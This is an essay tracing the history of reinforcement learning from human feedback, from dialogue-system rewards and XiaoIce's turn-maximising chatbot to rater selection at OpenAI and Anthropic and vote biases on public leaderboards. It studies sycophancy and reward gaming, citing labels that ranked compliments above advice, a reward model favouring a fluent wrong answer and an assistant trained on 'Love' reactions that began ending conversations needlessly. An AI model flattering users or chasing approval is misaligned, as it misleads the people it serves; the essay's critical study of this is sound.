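The difference that matters most for sycophancy is what training can change. ELVIS chose among a few scripts, none of which complimented the caller or told her that Kim's meeting was at whatever time she hoped, so a reward for satisfaction could not have taught it to flatter. A language model can produce almost any sentence, including flattering ones. Walker's work shows that satisfaction could serve as a reward long before RLHF, but experiments with ELVIS could not have revealed the risk of sycophancy. The inventors of RLHF may or may not have known of her work.

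### Learning the reward from callers' answers

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns callers a task, so a system has no known goal against which to check whether a conversation succeeded. In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network to predict success, using conversations with simulated callers whose goals they knew. They then used its predictions as the reward when the system talked to paid volunteers. They avoided relying on callers' own ratings because these were inconsistent.

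A year later, the same Cambridge group returned to the ratings in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016). They trained a telephone system that gave callers information about some 150 restaurants, and fitted its reward model at the same time. At the end of a call, the system could ask, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The reward was 20 points for success, minus one for each turn, so a six-turn call earned 14 if it succeeded and -6 if it failed. After an initial period, the system asked the question only if the model's estimated probability of success was between 15% and 85%. Otherwise, the model's prediction set the reward.

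Callers' reports of success did not always match the official check. One caller was supposed to get the phone number and address of an expensive English restaurant. He forgot to ask for the address but was satisfied with what he heard and reported success, while the official check recorded a failure. His answer is arguably the fairer judgement of the system, which told him everything he asked for. Perceived and objective success can therefore differ because the task is artificial as well as because the user is mistaken. The wrong meeting time is a different case because that caller leaves with a false belief.

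Su and colleagues trained three copies of the system on 2,550 calls in total and needed to ask for feedback in only 454. In the other 2,096, the model's prediction matched the caller's rating about 95% of the time. Almost all the errors were failed calls that the model classified as successes. Callers considered 204 of these calls failures, but the model identified only 52% of them, so it rewarded the system for nearly a hundred failed calls. Su and colleagues attributed this bias towards predicting satisfaction to a shortage of failures in the data, since the system was improving as it learned.

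Even so, late in training, 91% of callers reported success with the system that used the learned reward, against 87% with one that took every answer at face value. The reward model reduced the effect of careless answers. But both figures again rely on callers' own reports, so they don't show which system gave more people the right address.

Within dialogue research, the line of descent from PARADISE is clear. Su and colleagues discussed it as a forerunner and noted that others had since used it as a reward. They also mentioned a 2012 study in which users ranked pairs of dialogues, on the grounds that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute scores. This method is close to the comparisons in RLHF, though Su and colleagues thought it too costly for real applications. They concluded that task success might be too simple a reward for commercial products, and that reaching "the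 highest levels of user satisfaction" would require work with experts in human interaction.

### Chatbots without a task

Some systems had no task to complete. In 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a university competition to build a "socialbot" that could chat about films, sport or politics through its Echo speaker. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry. In MILABOT, 22 programs proposed replies, and a policy picked one. If a user mentioned having two rabbits, one program might offer a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, and another might reply, "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits."

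That choice has no known correct answer. The team trained the policy on 200,000 labels from paid online workers and on recorded conversations with real users, who could score a conversation from 1 to 5. One variant learned directly from those scores. The team compared its variants in A/B tests, and the best one averaged 3.15 in the semi-finals, well above the average for all teams. Its conversations lasted between 14.5 and 16 turns, which Serban and colleagues took as a sign that it was probably the most engaging system in the competition.

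Su and colleagues subtracted a point for every extra turn, but now a high number of turns had become an achievement. The change partly makes sense, since people want to finish with a timetable service and may want to linger with a companion. But when there is no task, there is little else to measure besides how long the conversation lasts and how much the user likes it.

Microsoft explicitly aimed for long conversations with XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chatbot had reached 660 million users. Microsoft's main measure of success was the average number of conversation turns per session, alongside the number of active users. The average rose from 5 turns in the first version to 23 by 2018, compared with 9 for conversations between humans in the company's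 own study.

XiaoIce's designers described chat mathematically as a problem of maximising turns, but the system did not learn all its behaviour from the number of turns, the way an assistant learns from a reward model. They built it from separate parts, some hand-written, and used A/B tests to decide whether a new part improved it. One part changed the subject when a user's replies became flat, such as "OK" or "go on", and it added half a turn to the average. Another, which detected users' emotions, made no significant difference to session length, but the number of active users in the test rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

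Zhou and colleagues considered how the measure might mislead them. A chatbot can stretch a conversation by repeatedly asking "what do you mean?", but people will then stop coming back, so the team averaged over one to six months. They also kept adding practical skills, such as weather reports, that shortened sessions but made the product more useful. The long averaging period protects against tricks that annoy people, but offers little protection against replies that people enjoy and return for even though they do them no good.

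The training data for choosing replies show how this could happen. People labelled each candidate reply 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it would probably keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic, suited XiaoIce's character and was likely to drive the conversation. Zhou and colleagues give these examples:

| User's remark | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 |
|---|---|---|
| I feel so stupid. | Learn more and improve yourself. | That is what lots of smart people say about themselves. |
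| I have a pain in my stomach. | Have you been drinking hot water? | Come and talk to me, just distract yourself. |
| I did not pass the exam. | Don't worry, try it next time. | At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass. |

In the first row, the label ranks a compliment above advice, and in the second it ranks more conversation above a question about the pain. The third row is less clear, since the preferred reply is a dry joke. A handful of published examples can't show how often the labels favoured flattery, and the compliment may be kinder than a brusque instruction to study. But the scale measured whether a reply was empathetic and would drive the conversation, not whether it was true or would help.

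The longest recorded text conversation with XiaoIce lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that users might become addicted, or isolate themselves by talking only to the chatbot. They limited each session to 30 minutes, "for the sake of the user's health", and proposed that XiaoIce suggest going to bed when a user started a long conversation at two in the morning. These measures addressed users' welfare by limiting conversations, but they didn't change the measure of success, which was still the number of turns.

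## What did the inventors of preference training borrow from design research?

Judging by their papers, the inventors of preference training borrowed very little from design research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for RLHF, cites some work on dialogue systems and interactive design. But it credits its method to other machine learning researchers and its formula to statistics and psychology.

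A link between two fields is documented when a citation, an acknowledgement or someone's career establishes it. It is plausible when contact was likely but no document shows what passed between them, and unsupported when there is only a resemblance. Even a documented link doesn't prove influence, since researchers cite plenty of work they don't use.

### Choosing between video clips

Christiano worked at OpenAI and Leike at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their team trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The team fitted a reward model to these choices and used its output as the reward in training. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could do repeated backflips, although nobody had written a reward function for backflips.

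Christiano and colleagues wanted "non-expert users" to be able to teach programs, which sounds like a goal from usability research. But the contractors who gave most of the feedback did not decide what the programs should do, and nobody asked them which clips they liked. They had instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen", and the instructions defined "better". For a one-legged robot, moving to the right mattered most, and height was the tiebreaker. In one version of a driving game, overtaking other cars was good, and in another the car was supposed to stay level with them.

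The team also wanted to be economical with user feedback. They calculated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. This was a developer's cost of obtaining people's judgements, whereas ISO's definition of efficiency concerns the resources users use to reach their own goals.

Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the basic approach of two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for preferences closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. All three are machine learning papers. Akrour's team asked people to compare whole runs of a program's behaviour, and Wilson's team tested the idea with simulated answers. Both teams relied on features of the behaviour that researchers coded by hand, whereas Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural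 network to real people's comparisons of short clips.

The inventors of preference training chose comparisons over scores because people's comparisons were more consistent. In tests with computer-generated feedback, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores in the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. They therefore had a practical reason, independent of design practice, to ask for stated preferences.

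### The link to PARADISE

The reference list in Christiano and colleagues' paper does link their work to usability research. Among ten works on learning from ratings or rankings, they cite *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which El Asri, Geist and colleagues learned a reward from people's ratings of telephone conversations. They also cite the 2012 study in which users ranked pairs of dialogues, the method that Su's group in Cambridge thought too costly for real applications.

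El Asri and colleagues started from the problem that a caller gives one score to a whole conversation, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for each moment. They assumed that the score is approximately a sum:

score ≈ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + ...

Here r(s) is the reward for being in state s (for example, when the system has just misheard the caller), and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later moments less weight. If a caller gives a conversation 8 out of 10, its weighted rewards should add up to about 8. Least-squares regression finds the rewards that best fit all the scored conversations. Christiano's team similarly added up the predicted rewards over a clip, but fitted the totals to people's choices between clips instead of to scores.

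The ratings came from 1,734 conversations with a system for booking appointments. El Asri and colleagues first fitted a formula that predicted a caller's rating from the number of turns, speech recognition quality and task completion, much as PARADISE had done. They then used the formula to score simulated conversations, learned a reward from those scores, and trained a system on that reward. They compared the result with a system whose rules they had written by hand.

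| Average per simulated conversation | Hand-written rules | Learned from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated satisfaction (1 to 10) | 8.27 | 8.45 |
| Turns | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Utterances the system rejected as unclear | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Task completion | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Task completion here measures the quality of the chosen appointment, calculated as its value to the caller plus half its value to the system, with both values between 0 and 1. Training raised estimated satisfaction but reduced appointment quality by about a tenth. El Asri and colleagues call this a better compromise, and a caller in a hurry might agree. The published averages don't show whether the caller or the system lost more, and no real caller used the trained version. Still, optimising predicted satisfaction had reduced another measure of success a year before the RLHF paper appeared.

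El Asri and colleagues cite PARADISE for the effect of a conversation's length on satisfaction, and another paper on predicting the "quality and usability" of dialogue services. A chain of citations therefore runs from usability research to RLHF. Christiano and colleagues also had personal contact with two of El Asri's co-authors, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, whom they thank for reading drafts.

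It is less clear what Christiano's team took from this work. They cite El Asri in a list, without discussing the method, and don't state usability or user satisfaction as aims. Pietquin and Piot may have suggested technical improvements or just a missing reference. The work could plausibly have influenced the team's method, but the citation doesn't show that they took from it the idea that a good system satisfies its users.

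### Designers who judge bridges

Christiano and colleagues also cite four works that used human preferences outside reinforcement learning, one of which concerns product design. In *Introducing Machine Learning within an Interactive Evolutionary Design Environment* (2006), Machwe and Parmee describe a program that helps an engineer design bridges. Such a program generates a set of designs and uses the best ones as the starting point for the next set. It can calculate scores for the engineering and for some rules about appearance, but the designer also judges how each bridge looks.

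Judging one bridge after another is tiring, so Machwe and Parmee added machine learning to take over some of the assessment. In the same year, Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, trained a predictor to estimate the score a person would give. A reward model does the same job, but Christiano's team do not cite Kamalian's paper, so the claim that they borrowed the idea from it is unsupported. Both groups needed more judgements than people could comfortably supply, and they may have found the same solution independently.

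Machwe and Parmee call their research "user-centric", but their user is the designer at the computer. The people who will cross the bridge don't score anything. The 2017 paper does cite design research, but not the part that studies the people who use the finished product.

Another of the four works, Picbreeder, appeared at CHI in 2008 and let people evolve pictures online by choosing the ones they wanted to develop further. The other two concern animation and Super Mario. Christiano's team say only that these works optimise with human preferences in other settings, so we know they were aware of the works but not whether they borrowed from them.

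### TAMER and interactive machine learning

TAMER, a method for training a program by approval, resembles RLHF more closely. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch a program play a game and press one key to approve or another to disapprove. The program learned to predict the trainer's response to each possible action, and took the action with the highest prediction. Suppose it predicts 0.2 for dropping a Tetris piece at the left edge, and the trainer gives the move 1. The program then raises its estimate for similar moves to reduce the error of 0.8.

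People can't react to single actions in fast games. In one test game, the program had to act about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each keypress over the two to three actions the program had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris programs, after giving them instructions and time to practise. By the third game, the programs cleared 66 lines on average. The closest comparable method cleared 5 lines at that point and 50 at its best. Some slower methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program, and the method was meant to let such people teach. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009), Knox, Fasel and Stone argue that agents need simple forms of communication to be useful to non-technical users.

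Knox and Stone took the idea of shaping from B.F. Skinner's work on animals, in which a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour. They assumed that the trainer understands how success is measured and considers an action's long-term effects before pressing a key to rate it. The program could therefore pursue only immediate approval. The assumption is reasonable in Tetris, where an attentive player can see that a badly placed piece will cause trouble. But the woman who asks an assistant about her quarrel with a friend has to rate the reply before she knows how the friend will respond.

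Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER among approaches less similar to their own, and note that it also learned a reward function, though in much simpler settings. TAMER plausibly had some influence on their work. Shortly afterwards, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to tasks with more complex inputs, so the two methods continued to develop side by side.

HCI researchers had meanwhile been studying people who teach computers. In 2003 Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described interactive machine learning, in which a person gives examples, sees what the computer has learned, and corrects it. In their Crayons tool, a designer could paint over parts of an image, such as the hands, and the computer would learn to find them in other images. Fails and Olsen assumed that the designer knew the right answer but did not need to understand machine learning.

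Saleema Amershi and colleagues questioned a broader version of that assumption in their 2014 review, "Power to the People". The studies they reviewed suggested that people dislike answering one question after another, tend to give more praise than criticism, and often want to explain or demonstrate what they mean. Knox co-wrote the review, so TAMER had a documented connection to HCI. Christiano's team cite neither this review nor Fails and Olsen's paper.

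They did allow for human error, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. If the reward model would otherwise predict an 88% chance that someone prefers clip A, the adjusted prediction is

0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84

Even if clip A's score is far higher, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it cannot exceed 95%. This protects the reward model from careless clicks, which are as likely to favour one clip as the other, but not from a consistent bias. If raters usually prefer compliments, the reward model will learn to score compliments higher. Amershi's review described the habits of people who give feedback, which would have been a reason to look for such biases.

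### Utility, control theory and paired comparison

RLHF may descend from economics and engineering rather than design research. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) begins with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to consider both how good or bad an outcome is and how likely it is. Jeremy Bentham later proposed measuring pleasures and pains, and in 1931 Frank Ramsey published a quantitative treatment of belief and preference. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the person chooses as though maximising their probability-weighted average, called expected utility.

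The second line runs through control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed a way to calculate the value of a decision from the value of the situations it leads to. Walker later used this method to train ELVIS. Reinforcement learning combined Bellman's method with the psychology of reward. Lambert and colleagues argue that these methods suited problems with a clear measure of success, like minimising the energy a machine uses, and that human preferences don't have one. They use behavioural economics and philosophy to question whether preferences are stable, and whether different people's preferences can be combined into a single score.

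Lambert and colleagues mention HCI once in their history, citing researchers who have emphasised that a numerical model may miss some of the preferences that matter, and that the visual display of options affects what people choose. On this account, design researchers warned about preference models but did not help to create them.

This genealogy traces ideas persuasively, but it should meet the same standard of evidence as the claim about design. Lambert and colleagues connect landmark works to show which assumptions RLHF depends on, and they say that their history is not a survey. Christiano and colleagues cite and use reinforcement learning algorithms, so that part of the descent is documented. They do not cite Bentham, Ramsey, von Neumann or Bellman, and the evidence for descent from utility theory is in the mathematics.

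In their formal set-up, a person prefers one clip to another when its total reward is higher. That requires consistent preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy

r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)

which is impossible. If the three preferences are equally strong, the reward model's best fit gives all three clips the same score and predicts a coin toss for every pair, even though the person had a clear favourite each time. Utility theorists had worked on this requirement for decades, which makes their influence more than plausible, although it may have arrived through textbooks.

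Human-centred design has left no such trace in the equations. The closest similarity is in procedure, but there is no evidence that the procedure came from iterative design. Designers test a prototype again after revising it, and Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons while the program learned. When they collected them only at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. The team gave a technical explanation, which was that the program reached situations the early comparisons had not covered as it changed.

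The source of the formula for turning scores into choices is better documented, because Christiano and colleagues attribute it to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparison. They also relate it to work on choice by the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard and to Arpad Elo's chess ratings. A clip's reward predicts how often people will choose it over another clip, much as a chess player's rating predicts how often she will beat an opponent.

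The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, although Christiano's team do not cite him. He supposed that each item makes an impression that varies from one moment to the next, and that a person picks whichever impression is stronger at the time. If the impressions vary according to the normal distribution, then

P(A over B) = Φ((mA - mB)/s)

where mA and mB are the average impressions, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions, and Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. With s set to 1.7, gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 72%, 88% and 96%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 73%, 88% and 95%, so in practice the two are nearly interchangeable.

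Thurstone used paired comparisons to study how serious people thought various crimes were. Bradley and Terry used them in pork-tasting experiments. The method measures whatever quality people are asked to compare, so a person can say which of two crimes is worse without liking either. Christiano's contractors similarly judged which robot had moved further to the right. Developers can therefore use paired comparisons without aiming for user satisfaction. Satisfaction becomes a criterion only when developers ask people which answer they like or let them decide what "better" means.

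This history also suggests another possible reason why a rater resembles a participant in a product test. Design research and preference training may both have drawn on methods that psychologists and statisticians had developed for measuring judgements. In that case, the inventors of RLHF need not have read anything about design.

### The user in alignment research

A year after the clip experiments, Leike's group at DeepMind defined the problem in terms of the user. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Their plan follows the steps of RLHF, with the user giving the feedback.

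A user's intentions include more than being satisfied with a reply. If the woman with the quarrel intends to keep her friend, a reply that loses her the friendship fails her even if she loves it. But Leike and colleagues also say that training should produce behaviour "judged favorably by the user". They connect the two by assuming first that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough from data. This can fail in cases of sycophancy, where the reply the user judges favourably differs from the one that serves her intentions.

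Leike and colleagues' second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise one. They concede that yes-or-no questions are an exception, since checking an answer may be as hard as producing it, though they suggest asking for an explanation as well. Personal advice is difficult for another reason: the outcome is what happens between the two friends, and a person comparing replies sees only the text.

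Leike and colleagues limited their paper to one agent and one user. They set aside whose preferences should count, how to combine different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey, though they acknowledged that these questions are important. A usability evaluator following ISO's standard has to specify the users first, whereas Leike's group claimed that their approach would work with any user's preferences, given enough feedback.

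"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" names Isaac Asimov, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several AI researchers in its history of the alignment problem, but no designers. It cites El Asri's work as an example of feedback in the form of scores, which again documents contact with dialogue research. The claim that its idea of the user came from user-centred design is unsupported. By 2018 "user" was the ordinary word for anyone who operated software, and a computer scientist could use it without drawing on a theory of design.

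### Ryan Lowe's path to InstructGPT

Researchers can also bring ideas with them when they change jobs. Ryan Lowe worked on dialogue systems in Montreal, where he led the development of ADEM, a neural network published in 2017. Paid online workers scored replies to Twitter conversations from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they were, and ADEM learned to predict the scores. His co-authors included Iulian Serban, who led the work on the chatbot MILABOT. Lowe later joined OpenAI, where he co-wrote papers in 2020 and 2021 on using human feedback to train models to summarise texts, and then the InstructGPT paper.

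ADEM and reward models both predict how people will judge text. Lowe's team designed ADEM to evaluate chatbots, whereas reward models are also used to train them. Lowe's move from ADEM to InstructGPT is documented, but he can't have introduced the reward model to OpenAI. Christiano's team had already used one in 2017, and Lambert and colleagues trace its first use with large language models to a 2019 paper that Lowe did not co-author. He may well have brought practical knowledge of how people score replies, so it is plausible that dialogue evaluation had some influence on InstructGPT.

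### Papers that do not name their sources

A missing citation is limited evidence because alignment researchers often don't say where their ideas about people come from. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment, published between 2022 and 2025 in the main archive for language technology research, sorting them by topic and looking for the theories behind them. In 25 papers, alignment meant fitting a system to particular users, their intentions or their circumstances. This group's connection to social science was "often implicit", with researchers modelling users and their differing preferences without naming a theory.

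Dönmez and Falenska do not count how many of the 25 left the connection implicit. They looked for social science in general and had no category for design. Their review starts five years after the clip experiments and covers different publications, so it can't show what Christiano's team had read. It does show that researchers in this field can use ideas about users without citing a source. Some influence from design may therefore have gone unrecorded, especially in companies where researchers worked alongside product teams, but so may influence from economics, psychology or everyday experience with rating buttons.

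## Who stands in for the user when an assistant is trained?

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported training an assistant on the judgements of a small group of paid raters, who stood in for the user. OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic left more to the raters' own sense of what was helpful.

### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI found InstructGPT's raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by comparing their judgements with the researchers' own on which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. They also marked candidates' written replies to delicate requests and asked which cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. People who disagreed with the researchers about good answers were therefore less likely to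 become raters, a form of what Woolgar called configuring the user.

Of the nineteen raters who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), then American (17%). Over 96% of the prompts were in English, and most came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Before there were enough suitable prompts, the raters wrote some themselves as well as judging the answers, partly drawing on the uses that people had described when they applied for access.

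Raters had to work out what customers meant by their prompts, and skip a prompt if they couldn't tell. The instructions for the final evaluations defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. It should answer the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and should not ramble. In borderline cases, raters were to pick the answer they would rather get from an assistant helping them with the same task. These evaluations mostly put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, but the reward model learned from earlier training data, for which raters had put helpfulness first.

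The researchers' own preferences probably reached the model through the instructions they gave raters. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated a disclaimer that nobody could predict the result accurately and a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts.

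OpenAI also tested whether the results depended on this particular team. A second group of raters, who had not been screened or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Members of the second group agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the original raters. This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But the second group came from the same suppliers and did the same kind of paid work, so its agreement doesn't show that customers would have made the same choices. OpenAI also paid only one rater to judge most comparisons, so the data could not show where raters disagreed on them.

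Ouyang and colleagues discuss these limits under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" They name the raters, the customers who supplied the prompts, and themselves, since they wrote the instructions. A customer might be a company that wants people to spend as long as possible on its product, which those people may not want. The team does not claim that any of these groups is "the right source of preferences". They describe designing raters' interfaces as an interesting problem for HCI. They also surveyed the raters about their work, which made the raters the users whose satisfaction OpenAI measured. Fifteen of the 19 who replied strongly agreed that they were glad to have done the work.

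### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let workers interpret helpfulness "as they see fit" rather than trying to define it. Each worker chose a topic and chatted with a model. At every turn the worker saw two replies, picked the "more helpful and honest" one, and continued from there. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse of two.

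Detailed instructions limited the workers' discretion. The assistant was supposed to help as a friend or an expert in the subject would, with empathy for a difficult personal situation and a concise answer to a practical request. One example was a request for help getting a new dog to get along with the family cat. One bad reply called the pets cute and asked for more detail, and another passed on advice from the assistant's imaginary son Cody. A good reply gave correct advice and suggested a vet if serious problems arose. A worker following these instructions would probably look for sympathy in a reply about the quarrel with a friend, but would have to decide alone whether a good friend would tell the woman she was wrong.

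Most of Anthropic's data came from workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. At one stage, about 20 people had produced some 80% of it. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by reading their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not select workers for agreement with the researchers, and when they later checked about 320 comparisons, researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Compared with OpenAI, whose screening favoured the researchers' idea of a good answer, Anthropic depended more on the taste of a few prolific workers.

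Workers were also told to check facts and not to reward false statements. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to check much, and found that they often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. The reward model could make similar mistakes. In one test, the question was how US presidential elections work. The first reply was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to try Google, and the second was a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the second much higher. People had written both replies for the test, so the replies may have been unlike anything in the training data. But a worker who didn't need to understand the election could easily make the same choice.

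### What raters cannot see

ISO's definition of usability requires a specified user, goal and context. Raters had only some of this information.

| | Usability test | OpenAI's rater | Anthropic's worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Someone from the group the product is for | A contractor, usually judging a customer's request | A worker judging replies to their own request |
| Goal | Set in advance | Inferred from the prompt | Chosen for a paid conversation |
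| Context | Described by the evaluator | Hidden | A chat in the rating interface |
| Evidence of success | Whether the person finishes the task, and how long it takes | How the answer reads | How the reply reads and, sometimes, how the chat continues |

A user who follows instructions to connect a printer finds out whether they work. A rater comparing two sets of instructions has no printer to test them on, so could prefer clear instructions written for the wrong printer. The rater can report which answer seems better, but has to guess whether it would work and how much time it would save the user.

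Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first asked raters to mark potentially harmful answers. Without context, raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text, so the team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an answer contained violence or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant to give.

Usability tests share some of these weaknesses. Companies have used their own staff as test users, testers have made up the tasks, and few participants have had to keep using the product afterwards. OpenAI's prompts also covered a far wider range of real requests than a laboratory could. A rater's distance can even help. Someone who has not quarrelled with a friend may judge the two replies more fairly than the woman who has, provided the rater assumes she wants to keep the friendship rather than be reassured.

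### Measuring people as they use a product

Software companies can also collect judgements from real users, but they then usually know less about what each person is trying to do. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (2010), by Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu at Google, proposed five categories of measures, known by their initials as HEART.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
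| Happiness | Attitudes, including satisfaction | A weekly survey on Google's personalised homepage |
| Engagement | How often or how intensively people use a product | Share of active Gmail users who visit on at least five days a week |
| Adoption | How many people start using it | New accounts in the past seven days |
| Retention | How many people keep using it | Share of one week's active users who are still active three months later |
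| Task success | Effectiveness, efficiency and errors | Errors when Google Maps offered one search box instead of two |

Two of the categories, happiness and task success, cover the three components of ISO's definition. Rodden and colleagues describe these two as generalisations of existing measures, which documents that they came from usability research. The other three measure use, which companies could now record for millions of people. Continued use suggests a product is worth having, but it can also reflect habit. Rodden and colleagues thought engagement might mean little in an office, where people have to use the software.

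The 2010 HEART paper acknowledges that usage figures are ambiguous. Page views can rise because people like a feature or because they are lost and clicking around to escape, and server logs often don't show which task someone was attempting. The paper therefore advises teams to agree on goals before choosing measures, and to compare the results with usability and field studies. People then interpret the figures and decide what to change. Like a training reward, HEART turns users' behaviour into scores, but the paper doesn't propose training anything on those scores.

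Teams could use an A/B test to compare two designs on any of these measures. Google gave some Maps users the single search box and compared their errors with those of people who still had both boxes. People adapted well to the single box, so Google could remove the other. When a company assigns people at random, an A/B test gives strong evidence that the change caused the difference. It can't show that the company measured the right thing or waited long enough. For example, satisfaction with the personalised homepage fell after a redesign and then recovered as people got used to it.

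Feedback buttons let a company train an assistant on the reactions of its own users. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction on a message. They trained one assistant with a moderate weight on this prediction and another with a heavy weight, then compared both with the original in a live A/B test. The rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the heavy one. The assistant trained with the heavy weight also started to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because users often leave a Love reaction when they say goodbye.

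Unlike a hired rater, a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has a real request and knows its context. But the company doesn't learn from the click what she wanted, and it gets no feedback from people who ignore the buttons. OpenAI used data from such clicks in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, an important case in the debate about sycophancy.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards collect comparisons from anyone who visits. On Chatbot Arena, now Arena.ai, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits scores to the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, much as developers fit a reward model. Visitors usually write their own questions, but some may only be testing the models and have no use for the answer.

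People comparing two answers tend to choose the longer one. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then invited people to compare the assistants' answers online and at a conference on language models. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long. Longer answers may have won partly because they were better, since the weaker assistants often gave very short ones.

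To separate style from the rest of a model's appeal, leaderboards add it to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA - rB + g × d)))

Here d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, measured in standard deviations. g is that feature's weight, which the leaderboard estimates from the votes. Huang and colleagues estimated g for length at 0.17 in their first round and 0.39 in their second. At 0.39, if two models have equal scores and their answers differ only in length, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 60% of the time. In the first round, lists and bold text had larger weights than length.

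Adjusting for style can change which model ranks first. An assistant that NVIDIA trained from the same base model scored 1,182 before the adjustment and the best agent-trained one scored 1,161, but afterward they were level at 1,094 and 1,095. Arena.ai has shown style-adjusted scores by default since May 2025.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest of these recent studies, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. It estimated the effect of each feature while holding the other features and the model constant. Responses with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, and responses one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% for bold text and 52% for length. Varied vocabulary had a larger effect than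 either.

These effects are much smaller than the 72% figure suggests, partly because Zilinskas and colleagues allowed for differences between models. Extra length also mattered more among shorter answers, where one standard deviation went with 45% higher odds, compared with 6% among longer ones. People may want an answer to be long enough and care less about length after that.

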